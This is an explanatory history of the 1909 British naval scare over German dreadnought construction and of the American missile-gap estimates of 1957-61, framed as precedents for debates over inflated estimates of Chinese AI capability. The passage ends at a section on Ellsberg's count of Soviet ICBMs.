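# The British naval scare of 1909 as a precedent for inflated estimates of a rival's AI capability

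## The Admiralty's estimate and the campaign for eight battleships

The naval scare of 1909 was a political crisis in Britain over the speed at which Germany was building battleships. In the winter of 1908–09 the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, concluded that Germany was secretly starting warships ahead of its published programme and might catch up with Britain by 1912. Parliament, which had voted two large warships the year before, agreed to eight in 1909. The forecasts behind that decision proved wrong, and critics from David Lloyd George onwards have suspected that the scare was invented.

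People still draw lessons from the episode, though not all the same ones. Lord Noel-Baker cited it in Parliament in 1979 when discussing Soviet armaments. *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, on the campaign site Arming All Sides, quotes his warning about "how dangerous it is to make unsupported allegations" of this kind. *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* (Bellin, 2023) draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a leading navy grows complacent, and points out that China's fleet had set off no comparable alarm in Washington. Scares of this sort now also come up in arguments about Chinese artificial intelligence.

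### Ships and timetables

HMS *Dreadnought* joined the Royal Navy in December 1906. Its main armament consisted entirely of heavy guns, and it outclassed every other battleship afloat, including Britain's own. The name soon covered the whole type, and in 1909 British politicians also used it for battle cruisers, which carried similar guns but gave up armour for speed. Everyone came to measure naval strength in dreadnoughts. Sondhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* explains that the new type cancelled Britain's existing lead in battleships, so Germany could compete without first having to overcome it.

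British confidence rested on the two-power standard, the rule that the Royal Navy should have more modern battleships and battle cruisers than the next two navies combined.

Germany built its fleet to a public timetable. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, had steered a series of Fleet Laws through the Reichstag since 1898. These laws set the number of large ships Germany would begin each year. The number was three at first, but a 1908 amendment changed it to four a year until 1911 and two a year after that. Tirpitz wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. *The Making of a Naval Race*, published by 1914-1918-online, says he meant to use it as leverage to make London accept Germany as an equal world power.

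Britain had no such law. Parliament approved ships one year at a time. Under the Liberal government that took office in December 1905, it had approved three, three again, and then two for 1908–09.

The German financial year began on 1 April, and the yards normally got their contracts after that date. As long as Germany kept to these dates, the Admiralty could look up when each ship would be started, add a building time, and know the size of the German fleet two or three years ahead.

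### What Germany could build

The older half of the Admiralty's estimate concerned capacity, meaning what Germany could produce if it used all its yards and factories, regardless of what it planned. *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, a 2010 study by the historian Matthew Seligmann, uses the Admiralty's surviving files to trace where this judgement came from. Britain had no secret service until the end of 1909, and the navy got £500 a year for secret work. The Naval Intelligence Department relied mostly on German newspapers, Reichstag debates and letters from the naval attaché in Berlin, an embassy officer who toured the yards openly.

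In September 1905 the attaché, Captain Reginald Allenby, considered whether German yards could rebuild the Russian fleet that Japan had just destroyed. He thought that four of the best private yards could begin five of the largest battleships at once and hand over ten within five years. A month later Britain laid the keel of the *Dreadnought*, and his estimate was out of date because many German slips (the sloping berths on which a yard builds a hull) were too small for ships of the new size. Commander Philip Dumas, the next attaché, made a new estimate in October 1906. He estimated that Germany could build nine battleships and three battle cruisers in two years and nine months if every yard worked at full capacity. If speed mattered more than numbers, he thought six yards could each deliver one battleship in two years.

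Officials in London were calm about this because the speed of building a dreadnought depended on its turrets, which, with their guns and mountings, took longer to make than the ship itself. Most of Germany's heavy naval guns came from one firm, Krupp of Essen, so the Admiralty wanted information about it.

Krupp often let foreign officers visit its works. Dumas went in September 1906 and found signs of new building "visible everywhere", although the management denied any special expansion. On a second visit, in August 1907, he found two new workshops, each with a floor of 22,000 square metres, which the firm was building solely for German navy and Prussian orders. That October he told Captain Slade, the new Director of Naval Intelligence, that the new shops should cope with "all possible requirements of the future".

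In July 1908 Slade concluded that once Krupp's new plant was running, Germany could produce guns as fast as hulls and double its output. He estimated that it could then build eight or nine battleships a year, each ready in two and a half to three years. Two months earlier the Controller, the admiral in charge of British shipbuilding, had put Britain's maximum at six a year, each ready in two years. By these estimates Germany could start more ships than Britain, though Britain would finish each one sooner. Seligmann considers Slade's figure doubtful. It caused no alarm at the time, because the Fleet Law provided for four ships a year and Germany might have neither the money nor the wish to build eight.

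### The early contracts

What changed matters was evidence of acceleration: that Germany was ordering and starting ships ahead of the programme, presumably to finish them early.

The first rumour reached the American naval attaché in Berlin in late July 1908. Dumas, the British attaché, was then in his last week in the post and seems to have carried the news home by word of mouth. On 14 August Admiral Sir John Fisher, the First Sea Lord and professional head of the navy, passed it to Reginald McKenna, the First Lord and the minister responsible. Fisher had heard that the Germans planned to begin one more dreadnought than expected, because of "slackness of work" in their yards. Dumas later maintained that the rumour had come with this harmless explanation, that trade was bad and the yards wanted to keep their men. He wrote those accounts after the event, but Fisher's letter bears them out.

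Captain Herbert Heath, who succeeded Dumas, immediately toured the German ports. On 13 October the *Berliner Tageblatt* reported that the navy had already assigned contracts for two battleships of the 1909 programme, and Heath confirmed it. A week later he wrote that the contracts had gone out at least six months early and before the Reichstag had voted the money. In early November he put the number at three ships, with work on the materials under way. By January the Schichau yard at Danzig was collecting material for one of them.

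Slade had written as early as October 1907 that Britain could no longer count on building faster than Germany, and the early contracts made this concern urgent. Slade minuted on 21 October that if Germany began its ships six months ahead of the financial year, it could finish them in little more than two years. The next day Slade wrote in a diary entry that Germany intended to lay down eight ships by the following Christmas. Eight had been the upper limit in July, but Slade now treated it as Germany's plan, and the new evidence for this was two contracts.

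The Admiralty sought a second opinion from Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and a director of the arms firm Vickers, who had spied for the navy on business trips for years. In late February 1909 Dawson went to Hamburg, where Blohm und Voss let him into the commercial side of its yard. He saw that the firm had laid down no warships beyond those the Admiralty knew of. But the men were hurrying one ship along, perhaps to clear its slip, and the yard was assembling material for a vessel it had not yet begun. The Schichau works at Danzig turned him away, so he walked out on the harbour ice to look at the yard. A small cruiser that should have been on the slip was already in the water, and the yard had started a battleship's keel in its place, weeks before it was due to have a contract.

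This was good evidence that one ship had started early, but Dawson reported it only on 1 March, after the cabinet had decided.

At about the same time, an Argentine commission that was in Europe to buy battleships told the Admiralty that about a hundred heavy guns were nearing completion at Essen, and that one battleship had been under construction for four months though its official order was still a month away. The most alarming claim came from a representative of Erhardt, another German arms firm and not a neutral source. In December 1908 he told the British military attaché in Constantinople that Krupp would make parts in secret so that Germany could suddenly begin enough battleships to equal England.

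Nickel purchases were also treated as evidence. The metal is used in armour plate and heavy guns, so unusual purchases suggested unusual production, and in January 1909 one of the Sea Lords was already citing "enormous purchases" as proof. Dawson supplied figures through Vickers. A leading German producer had stopped exporting, which left some 700 extra tons in the country, and Krupp was buying 1,020 tons for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year. The Krupp figure is the most striking, but Dawson's report of it is dated 17 June 1909, too late to have contributed to the alarm that spring.

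### Mulliner

H. H. Mulliner, rather than Heath or Dawson, was the informant the public came to know. He managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, which, according to Grace's Guide, three shipbuilding firms jointly owned and had equipped at great expense to make naval guns. In May 1906 Mulliner warned the Admiralty, through a general at the War Office, that Krupp was expanding enormously. *German Gun-Making*, a newspaper cable of June 1909 on Papers Past, quotes part of the warning, which said the extensions would allow an output "far in excess of the whole capacity" of Britain. Captain Henry Jackson, then Controller, read the letter and minuted, "A confirmation of this intelligence from an unprejudiced source is desirable."

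Mulliner's company had the plant and needed the orders, which explains what Jackson meant. Even in March 1909, McKenna told the Commons that the Admiralty had the firm on its list for gun mountings but not, he thought, for the twelve-inch guns that dreadnoughts carried (Hansard, 1909).

The warning was not new to the Admiralty. Rear-Admiral Sir John Jellicoe wrote in 1909 that the Admiralty had known of the extensions at Essen since 1905. When Mulliner wrote again in July 1908, Slade remarked that the letter only confirmed what the attachés had been reporting.

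After losing his post, Mulliner took his grievance to the newspapers. In December 1909, the Gisborne Times (1909) reported, he claimed that his interviews with ministers the previous February had persuaded the government. Arming All Sides treats a meeting at Downing Street on 3 March 1909 as the turning point, because the enlarged naval estimates appeared about ten days later. That meeting came too late to be the turning point, since the cabinet had reached its settlement on 24 February. The February interviews may have strengthened the resolve of a minister or two, but McKenna had asked the cabinet for six ships in early December 1908, and Seligmann finds that the Admiralty was working from its own sources by then.

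### Six, four, eight

McKenna was an unlikely man to ask for more dreadnoughts. He was a former Financial Secretary to the Treasury, known for economy, and Herbert Asquith, the Prime Minister, had sent him to the Admiralty in 1908 to keep the admirals' spending down. Within weeks he sided with Fisher. The two wanted at least four dreadnoughts for 1909–10 and preferably six. Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Winston Churchill, at the Board of Trade, wanted no more than four. They spoke for the many Liberals who had won their seats in 1906 promising to spend less on arms and more on social programmes. Lloyd George warned Asquith on 2 February that naval spending of £38 million would drive the party's radicals to "open sedition".

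The Admiralty compared this with its forecast of German strength in the spring of 1912. Earlier programmes accounted for five German dreadnoughts, and the Fleet Law added four for 1908–09 and four for 1909–10. The total of 13 was the most Germany could have by that spring on the old timetable. If the yards ran ahead of the timetable, the next year's four might also be ready, making 17. If Germany then brought forward another four in the same way, the total might reach 21.

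Britain would have 18 by the same date, one more than the low estimate of 17 for Germany and three fewer than the high estimate of 21. No document explains the figure of 18, but it seems to combine the twelve ships already built or under construction with the six the Admiralty first requested.

Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, presented the German totals to the German ambassador in early January. He said the higher ones assumed that Germany used its "full shipbuilding capacity apart from financial restrictions". That is a large assumption, and it makes the figure of 21 more an estimate of capacity than a prediction.

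On 15 January 1909 the Sea Lords, the naval officers on the Admiralty's board, signed a statement affirming that Germany was accelerating its battleship construction. They let it be known that they would resign together if the cabinet ignored them. Four days later Sir Alfred Winsloe, the Fourth Sea Lord, wrote privately to a fellow officer that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912 and possibly 21, and "consequently we cannot afford to hesitate". Winsloe had no reason to mislead a fellow officer, so the letter is good evidence that the board believed its own numbers.

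Fisher and McKenna now raised their demand to eight battleships. On 24 February the cabinet agreed to lay down four ships in 1909–10 and four more by April 1910 if German building made them necessary. Churchill summarized that the Admiralty had asked for six, the economists had offered four, "and we finally compromised on eight" (reprinted by the International Churchill Society, 2017).

### The Commons debate

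McKenna presented estimates of £35,142,700 on 16 March 1909, an increase of £2.8 million. He told the House that the difficulty was that "we do not know, as we thought we did" the rate of German building (Hansard, 1909). A year earlier the Admiralty had expected Germany to have nine dreadnoughts by the spring of 1911. McKenna now reckoned that it might have 13 complete during that year, against 16 British ones.

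Later writers usually quote these figures, which are easy to confuse with the Admiralty's internal forecast because both include the same 13 German ships. On the old timetable Germany would have had them by the spring of 1912, but McKenna told the House that it might have them in 1911. For April 1912 he gave 17 German ships against 20 British, and the 20 included the four that the government had not yet decided to build.

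| Who made the forecast | For when | German dreadnoughts | British dreadnoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiralty, old timetable | Spring 1912 | 13 | 18 |
| Admiralty, with acceleration | Spring 1912 | 17 | 18 |
| Admiralty, at most | Spring 1912 | 21 | 18 |
| McKenna in the Commons | During 1911 | 13 | 16 |
| McKenna in the Commons | April 1912 | 17 | 20, with the four conditional ships |
| Balfour in the Commons | July 1911 | 17 | 14 |
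| Balfour in the Commons | April 1912 | 21, conceivably 25 | 20 |

Arthur Balfour, who led the opposition Unionists (the Conservatives and their allies), based his higher numbers on two assumptions. He believed Germany had laid down the four early ships in November 1908, making eight for that year, and he assumed both countries would take two years to build a ship. Eight more in 1909 would give Germany 21, and another four in April 1910 would give it 25. McKenna thought the Germans would need longer and did not expect the thirteenth ship before August 1911. Balfour reasonably replied that British yards had also been taking more than two years lately, so any allowance for delay should apply to both sides. Neither man gave the House a record of how long a German dreadnought had taken to build, and none was yet finished.

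Asquith took a middle position, saying that 13 German ships in the spring of 1912 were "a certainty" and 17 "a possibility", and that the four conditional ships were meant for the case in which Germany had 17. He added that Germany had expressly declared that it did not intend to accelerate its shipbuilding, and that the British government believed this, although the declaration was not a binding pledge.

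Late in the exchange, McKenna told the House all he knew about the four early ships. One had been laid down and two had not, though he believed the yards had collected material for those two. He knew nothing about the fourth. Heath had first reported two early contracts and then three, and McKenna was now asking for a doubled programme on the basis of four ships, only one of which he knew had been laid down. The Spectator (1909) declined to go into the government's figures because it found them "so confused and so tentative".

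The Navy League, a pressure group, had been calling for eight ships since the autumn. George Wyndham, a Conservative MP, turned the demand into the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait," which the *Daily Mail* was printing by 19 March. According to Sondhaus, British gun factories could arm at most about eight dreadnoughts a year, although the Controller had put the limit at six ten months earlier.

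The radicals forced a vote on 17 March and lost it by 322 to 83. Lloyd George and Churchill, seeing that the House would sooner or later authorise all eight, offered to settle for a definite six, but their offer failed. In late July Asquith asked for the conditional four, and the Commons agreed by 280 votes to 98, with forty-two Liberals against. By then Italy and Austria-Hungary had also begun dreadnought programmes, and fear for Britain's position in the Mediterranean, as well as fear of Germany, helped win approval for the second four ships.

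## What Germany built, and why the estimate was wrong

Germany had nine dreadnoughts in service at the end of March 1912, and a tenth joined them on 1 May. Three years earlier the Admiralty had forecast 17 for that spring, or 21 at most. The completion dates below come from Sondhaus.

| Programme year | Ships, with month of completion | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–07 | *Nassau* (October 1909), *Westfalen* (November 1909) | 2 |
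| 1907–08 | *Rheinland* (April 1910), *Posen* (May 1910), *Von der Tann* (September 1910) | 5 |
| 1908–09 | *Thüringen* (July 1911), *Ostfriesland* and *Helgoland* (August 1911), *Moltke* (September 1911) | 9 |
| 1909–10 | *Oldenburg* (May 1912), *Goeben* (July 1912), *Kaiser* (August 1912), *Friedrich der Grosse* (October 1912) | 13 |

Germany had five dreadnoughts at the beginning of 1911. Even before the scare, the Admiralty had expected it to have nine by that spring. McKenna had told the Commons that Germany might have 13 during the year, but it ended the year with nine. Balfour's figure for July 1911 was 17, but Germany completed only its sixth that month.

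Seligmann counts ten German ships by the spring of 1912. The total was nine until *Oldenburg* entered service on 1 May. Including *Blücher*, a large cruiser of 1909 that the British but not the Germans classed as a battle cruiser, would bring the March total to ten. The Admiralty left *Blücher* out of its forecast of 13, so a fair comparison should exclude it too.

Germany completed its seventeenth ship, *Prinzregent Luitpold*, in August 1913, sixteen months later than forecast. (Sondhaus gives the date as August 1912, but this is almost certainly a misprint, because two sister ships begun three months earlier were not ready until the middle of 1913.) It completed the twenty-first, *Markgraf*, in October 1914, two months into the war.

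Even the low forecast was too high. Asquith had called 13 German ships by the spring of 1912 "a certainty", but Germany did not have 13 until October. Tirpitz had forecast the timing correctly. On 17 March 1909, the day after the Commons debate opened, he told the Reichstag's budget committee that Germany would have 13 ships only late in 1912.

### From promise to delivery

To see the error, suppose the German navy office promised a battleship to a yard in mid-October 1908, with an official contract date of 1 April 1909. Slade reckoned that a ship begun so early would take little more than two years. If that means 26 months from the promise, the ship would be ready in December 1910. According to Seligmann, German yards needed 36 to 40 months for a large ship. If those months are counted from the official contract date, the ship would be finished between April and August 1912.

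The real ships were *Oldenburg*, which the navy office had promised to Schichau, and the battle cruiser *Goeben*, which it had promised to Blohm und Voss. *Oldenburg* took 37 months from the official date and *Goeben* took 39. They took about 42 and 44 months from the promise, so the early start did not get them finished sooner.

The forecast of 17 depended even more on building speed than on early orders. To have 17 ships by April 1912, Germany needed the four ships of its 1910–11 programme. If it had promised those to the yards six months early as well, in October 1909, the yards would have had 30 months to finish them, but at their normal pace they would have delivered them between October 1912 and February 1913. Germany did not repeat the early orders. In Hansard's *HC Deb 02 March 1910 vol 14 cc833-4* (1910), McKenna said that Germany had 13 ships complete or under construction and was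 understood not to have ordered the next four.

In the Admiralty's defence, the first two German dreadnoughts were built quickly if measured from keel-laying. *Nassau* entered service after 26 months and *Westfalen* after 27, close to Slade's figure. But both belonged to the 1906–07 programme, and Sondhaus attributes delays of over a year on these two ships to changes in their design. Measured from the start of that budget year, *Nassau* took 42 months. The next eleven ships took between 37 and about 42 months from the start of their own budget years. The date a keel was laid, such as the one Dawson saw from the ice at Danzig, was therefore a poor guide to the delivery date. The Admiralty could not have known these completion times in March 1909, because none of the ships was finished.

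A year later the Admiralty was relying on Germany's own completion dates. In March 1910 McKenna read the Commons the dates for six ships, including 8 April 1912 for both *Oldenburg* and *Goeben*. When a member asked whether British information supported them, McKenna replied, "We have to accept the official dates," according to Hansard. One of the six ships was completed on its official date, and the other five were up to about three months late.

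### What the Admiralty missed

The Admiralty had been right about the contracts. At the end of March 1909 Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag that the navy office had promised the contracts for the two ships the previous autumn, months early. He said it had done so to get a better price, which is plausible, since yards short of work bid low. The contractors knew they would not be paid until the Reichstag voted the money. Schichau may have begun early to keep its workmen, but the navy office had not told it to and still expected delivery 36 months after 1 April 1909.

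Dumas later said he had told the Admiralty much the same in August 1908. In March 1909 a German naval officer told Heath that private yards would probably prepare material on the mere possibility of an order. So London had also received the innocent explanation from British officers, in one case months before Tirpitz gave it.

The estimate was wrong because it assumed that ships ordered early would be finished early. Seligmann finds two causes of slow German building that the surviving Admiralty papers hardly mention. The first was the navy office's procurement system. Officials changed designs in haste and had to correct avoidable errors, and important parts failed their inspections or waited too long for them. The second was the supply of armour. A combine of Krupp and the Dillingen works made almost all the navy's plate. Deliveries were usually late, which held up the whole ship, and the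 navy office could do little about it because it had no real alternative.

British officers had watched Krupp remove the old limit on German output, the supply of guns and turrets, and concluded that Germany could now build as fast as Britain. As far as the surviving papers show, they did not ask what would limit output next. Seligmann considers this the most likely explanation for the error, but the full basis of the estimate has not survived.

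Money also limited German shipbuilding. Sondhaus considers Britain's failure to allow for Germany's domestic troubles its most important miscalculation of these years. The Reichstag defeated Chancellor Bülow's tax reform in June 1909, and he resigned the next month. In November Churchill sent the cabinet a report on German finance, with a note that the limits on naval expansion were becoming "terribly effective". They made it hard for Germany to go beyond its programme, but that programme was already large. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 13 March 1911 vol 22 cc1857-8* (1911), Germany spent £29.4 million on new warships and their armament over three years, against Britain's £34.5 million.

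Tirpitz was partly to blame for the disbelief in London. Seligmann says Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, and then had to admit it. In January 1909, by Sondhaus's account, he did nothing to dispel the rumour because he wanted to see what Britain's estimates would look like. On 10 March Grey suggested that each country let the other's naval attaché inspect its large ships under construction, which could have settled the question. Germany refused because Tirpitz wanted to hide the size and quality of his newest designs.

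He also instructed the German naval attaché in London to tell Fisher that Krupp had gathered materials on its own initiative. The message arrived on 27 March, too late to affect the debate. Fisher wrote to a courtier that day that "we must have a large margin against lying!" Schichau still would not let Heath into its yard. After it refused him again in May, Heath wrote sarcastically that he would have liked to see *Oldenburg*'s progress after a mere seven weeks of official work. He took the refusal as a sign of guilt, though a navy guarding its designs would also have refused him.

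Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, wrote in 1910 that the important point was not what the Germans said they had done or intended, "but what they can do when the need arises". This is a reasonable rule for a navy that must not lose. It also meant that no assurance from Tirpitz could help, because an assurance concerns intentions. But the rule works only if the estimate of capacity is accurate, and the Admiralty had got that estimate wrong.

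### Sincere or invented

Lloyd George dismissed the reports at the time as "contractors' gossip" and "false information to frighten us". Historians who doubt the scare have made different charges. A. J. A. Morris, whose book *The Scaremongers* Seligmann quotes, held that the fears rested on "assumption and suspicion" rather than irrefutable evidence. That could be true even if the men who voiced those fears sincerely believed them. Nicholas Lambert wrote in 2006 that the pre-war Admiralty "exploited public perceptions of a challenge for political and budgetary advantage", which comes close to an accusation of bad faith. However, Lambert was writing about the whole period, and Seligmann applies the remark to 1909.

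Tirpitz's admission refutes the charge that the information was false. To show that the alarm was sincere, Seligmann relies on private papers and on what people risked. McKenna had built his career on holding down spending, and he risked it by threatening to resign. He told Grey that he had "no doubt whatever" that Germany intended to build as many ships as its yards could manage. Together with Slade's diary and Winsloe's letter to a fellow officer, this is strong evidence that all three men believed in the danger. Seligmann also cites an internal Admiralty print of January 1913, which states as fact that *Oldenburg* and *Goeben* had their contracts "conditionally allotted in Autumn 1908". That is weaker evidence, because Tirpitz had said the same thing himself, and an officer could accept that the contracts were early without believing that the ships would be completed early.

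The Sea Lords as a group are harder to judge. They had pressed the cabinet for more money in December 1907, before there was any talk of early contracts. In September 1908, weeks before Heath reported the first two orders, Vice-Admiral Sir William May promised Fisher their support for a large programme. They were easy to convince because they already wanted the ships, though that does not make them dishonest.

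Seligmann concedes that Fisher's words prove little, since Fisher changed his arguments to suit the occasion. The case for his sincerity rests on his conduct. He had accepted cuts for years, but in 1909 he fought for eight ships even though it lost him support in the cabinet. This suggests he was sincere, but having settled for two ships the year before, he also had other reasons to refuse to compromise.

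Seligmann's evidence also leaves open why the Admiralty chose the most alarming interpretation of what it knew. He thinks paranoia unlikely in such hard-nosed men. He allows that officers who already distrusted Germany may have read their expectations into the reports, but he prefers to call them prudent, because having caught Tirpitz out once, they would not take his word about delivery dates. Prudence can explain why the Admiralty planned for 17 German ships, but not why Winsloe told a colleague, as a calculation, that Germany would have them.

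McKenna later maintained that Tirpitz had planned an acceleration and dropped it when the British grew suspicious. Sondhaus shows from the building dates that no acceleration took place, though the dates can't rule out an abandoned plan. Sondhaus also points out that Britain itself had begun the battleship *Collingwood* two months before Parliament approved the money.

### What the eight ships were worth

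Britain's lead of 15 dreadnoughts to Germany's nine at the end of March 1912 did not depend on the four conditional ships, none of which was yet in service. The British total was well below the 18 or 20 in the forecasts, partly because British yards had run late. It included only three of the eight ships ordered in 1909, *Colossus*, *Hercules* and *Orion*, all from the first four, which Lloyd George and Churchill had been willing to build. The earliest of the conditional ships, *Monarch*, was ready in April.

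The better defence of the four conditional ships is that they widened Britain's lead in 1914. By Sondhaus's dates, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts in service at the end of July, including the two that Australia and New Zealand had paid for, and Germany had 18. Without the four ships, Britain would have had 25, a lead of seven instead of eleven.

This subtraction makes the decision look better than it was, because Parliament voted on ships every year and could have ordered the four extra ships later, when German building times were clearer. Churchill and Lloyd George had proposed something similar, with four ships ordered at once and two more considered in 1910. On the other hand, the Admiralty replaced the two-power standard in April 1909 with a rule of sixty per cent superiority over Germany. In the spring of 1911 Britain had 27 dreadnoughts built or building against Germany's 17, which just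 about met the rule. Without the four extra ships, Britain would have had 23, a margin of 35 per cent. There was therefore a case for more ships even without any German acceleration, though it was the prospect of acceleration that had alarmed the public.

Churchill came to believe both that the estimate had been wrong and that Britain had been right to build the ships. In April 1909 he assured the Liberals of Dundee that the margin in 1912 would be "tremendous", as The Spectator's *17 April 1909, Page 3* (1909) reported. After the war, he maintained that he and Lloyd George had been right about the facts and figures. There had been no secret German dreadnoughts, and in his view Tirpitz had made no untrue statement about major construction, a kinder judgement than Seligmann's. Yet he also thought that he and Lloyd George had been "absolutely wrong in relation to the deep tides of destiny",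 and he praised McKenna for standing firm. Churchill had taken over the Admiralty in 1911 and had been glad of the ships. He justified building them by a war that came five years after the decision, which does not make the estimate correct.

*Orion* cost about £1.7 million and *Princess Royal* about £1.9 million, according to figures in Hansard, so the four conditional ships together cost roughly £7 million. The navy estimates rose from £35.1 million in 1909–10 to £44.4 million in 1911–12, and over £13 million of the later sum went on ships from earlier programmes.

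In February 1911 a member asked McKenna whether his wrong inference had cost the country many millions. McKenna denied it, saying that his statements of fact had been "strictly accurate" and that he took responsibility for what he had inferred from them (Hansard, *HC Deb 20 February 1911 vol 21 cc1545-6*). Another member asked, "Will the inference be right this time?" The next day Robert Harcourt asked him why the four conditional ships had gone ahead in July 1909, when Asquith had justified them only by the possibility of 17 German ships (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 February 1911 vol 21 c1731*). McKenna put off his answer until the debate on the navy estimates. Opening that debate in March, he told the House that laying down ships earlier than necessary "involves waste" (Hansard). By that standard the wrong inference did cost money, unless Britain needed the four ships in 1912 for some other reason,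 such as the new Austrian and Italian dreadnoughts in the Mediterranean.

Lloyd George's "People's Budget" of April 1909 raised taxes on high incomes, land and inheritances to pay for both the fleet and social programmes. The House of Lords rejected it in November, which led to a constitutional crisis and a general election.

The effect on relations with Germany is harder to measure. The account on 1914-1918-online concludes that the naval race did not cause the decision for war in 1914 but left hostility and distrust that reduced the room for diplomacy. Sondhaus goes further, arguing that Britain's commitment to winning the race made war inevitable, but his own account of the negotiations does not fully support this. By the end of 1909 Tirpitz would accept a ratio of 15 British ships to 10 German, close to the 16 to 10 that the Admiralty wanted. The larger obstacle was that the new chancellor,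 Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Britain to promise neutrality if a third power attacked Germany. Grey refused because the promise would have undone Britain's understanding with France.

In September 1909 Tirpitz proposed a trade to the chancellor in which Britain would cancel all four conditional ships and Germany would cut its next programme from four ships to two. The plan also counted any ships from Australia and New Zealand against Britain's quota, a condition London would have refused. The German government made no new naval proposal that winter, and in April 1910 Britain began to lay down the conditional ships.

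## The missile gap, and how the old scares entered the argument about Chinese AI

Fifty years after the naval scare, the United States made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. From about 1957 to 1961, many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads. Writers who think Washington overrates Chinese AI usually cite this episode rather than the 1909 scare.

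The fear of a missile gap, like the Admiralty's fear, had some basis in fact. The Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The United States had no comparable ICBM success until November 1958. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the research institute RAND, wrote in his 2017 memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that the secret forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were most alarming in the summer of 1958. The Air Force and the CIA then expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. American retaliation still depended on bombers, and a large enough salvo might have destroyed most of them on the ground.

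Military officers, arms makers and prominent Democratic senators accused President Eisenhower's administration of letting the country fall behind. After some resistance, the administration increased missile production, according to Progressive Hub's *Sober assessment of hypersonic missile dangers needed not hyperbole*. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, used the charge in the 1960 presidential campaign. It is still unclear how far he believed it.

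### The estimate of August 1960

In August 1960, three months before the presidential election, the US intelligence agencies approved *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. It was a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgement agreed among the agencies, in which an agency that disagreed could record its dissent in a footnote. The agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was producing ICBMs. They had identified no troops training with the missiles and no launching site apart from the test range. They still believed that the Soviet Union had had about ten missiles ready for use since 1 January.

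Because the agencies had so little evidence, they reasoned from what Soviet planners ought to want. They calculated how many missiles it would take to cripple the bases of Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, in a single salvo, but the result varied too much with the assumptions to be usable. They then drew up three illustrative building programmes, based partly on Soviet production habits and "our sense of the tempo" of the work, and each agency chose the one it found most likely.

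The Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA, projected that the Soviet Union would have 400 launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force's intelligence chief projected 700, the Army and Navy projected 200, and the State Department and the Joint Staff settled between the CIA and the Air Force. The Admiralty in 1909 had two real contracts to argue from, but these estimates rested mostly on ideas about Soviet strategy, which explains how agencies with access to the same evidence could differ by a factor of three and a half.

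Each service's estimate also suited its budget. The Air Force operated the American bombers and ICBMs, and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. But the services' arguments were not equally good. The Air Force argued from Soviet doctrine, history and behaviour that the Soviet rulers would want outright military superiority and would build whatever that required. The Army's intelligence chief argued from the evidence, much of which was negative, and said that setting it aside as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation". A country deploying hundreds of ICBMs needs launch sites and trained crews, and nobody had found any. But American coverage of Soviet territory was still thin in 1960, so the agencies could easily have missed a site.

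### The correction

Estimates of the Soviet ICBM force began to fall in the spring of 1961. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), dated 8 May, the agency had forecast a year earlier that the Soviet Union would have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. It now thought 50 to 100 more likely, and noted that a rigid interpretation of the evidence could give fewer than 50. The joint estimate issued in June also put the force at 50 to 100, according to John D. Gresham of the Warfare History Network.

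Better evidence came from Corona, an American photographic satellite that flew several successful missions from that summer, and from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West and supplied material on the Soviet missile programme's difficulties. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, says his material did not immediately affect the estimates because it clashed so badly with what analysts expected and because they were not yet sure of him.

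On 21 September 1961, the agencies issued a new National Intelligence Estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers able to fire at the United States, which they called a "sharp downward revision". They had positively identified launch complexes for the first time, and had found that many areas they once suspected contained none. Censors have removed the passages explaining how they knew this, but the timing is consistent with the use of Corona satellite photographs.

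| Who made the estimate | When | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | May 1961 | 50–100 | possibly as many as 450 |
| Air Force, dissenting | September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Agencies jointly | September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The CIA had forecast six to fifteen times as many launchers for 1961 as the agencies estimated in September. The Army and Navy had been much closer, but their forecast was still at least twice the September estimate. The Air Force cut its 1960 figure by three quarters but still objected that the September estimate was too low.

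The American agencies thought the force was small because the Soviet leadership had chosen in about 1958 to deploy only a few of its first ICBMs, which were powerful and reliable but cumbersome, and to speed up work on a smaller successor. The agencies had mainly misjudged what the Soviet leaders had decided to do. Their assumption had been that a government with such strong reasons to build a large force would build one at the first opportunity. In 1909, by contrast, the Admiralty overrated what German yards could do.

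The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by exaggerating. He boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", and many Americans believed him. In the naval scare, by contrast, Tirpitz gave accurate delivery dates and London did not believe him.

The same agencies had forecast shorter-range missiles accurately. In August 1960 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have 250 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles by mid-1961, and in September 1961 they counted 250 to 300, most of them within range of Western Europe. So the agencies did not inflate every estimate, but they went wrong about the weapon that Americans feared most and for which the agencies had the least evidence.

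### Ellsberg's four missiles

Many retellings of the missile gap give a more dramatic figure. Ellsberg wrote that the 1961 estimate found "exactly four ICBMs" in the Soviet Union, all at Plesetsk in the north, when the United States had about forty, which would have been a ten-to-one American lead.

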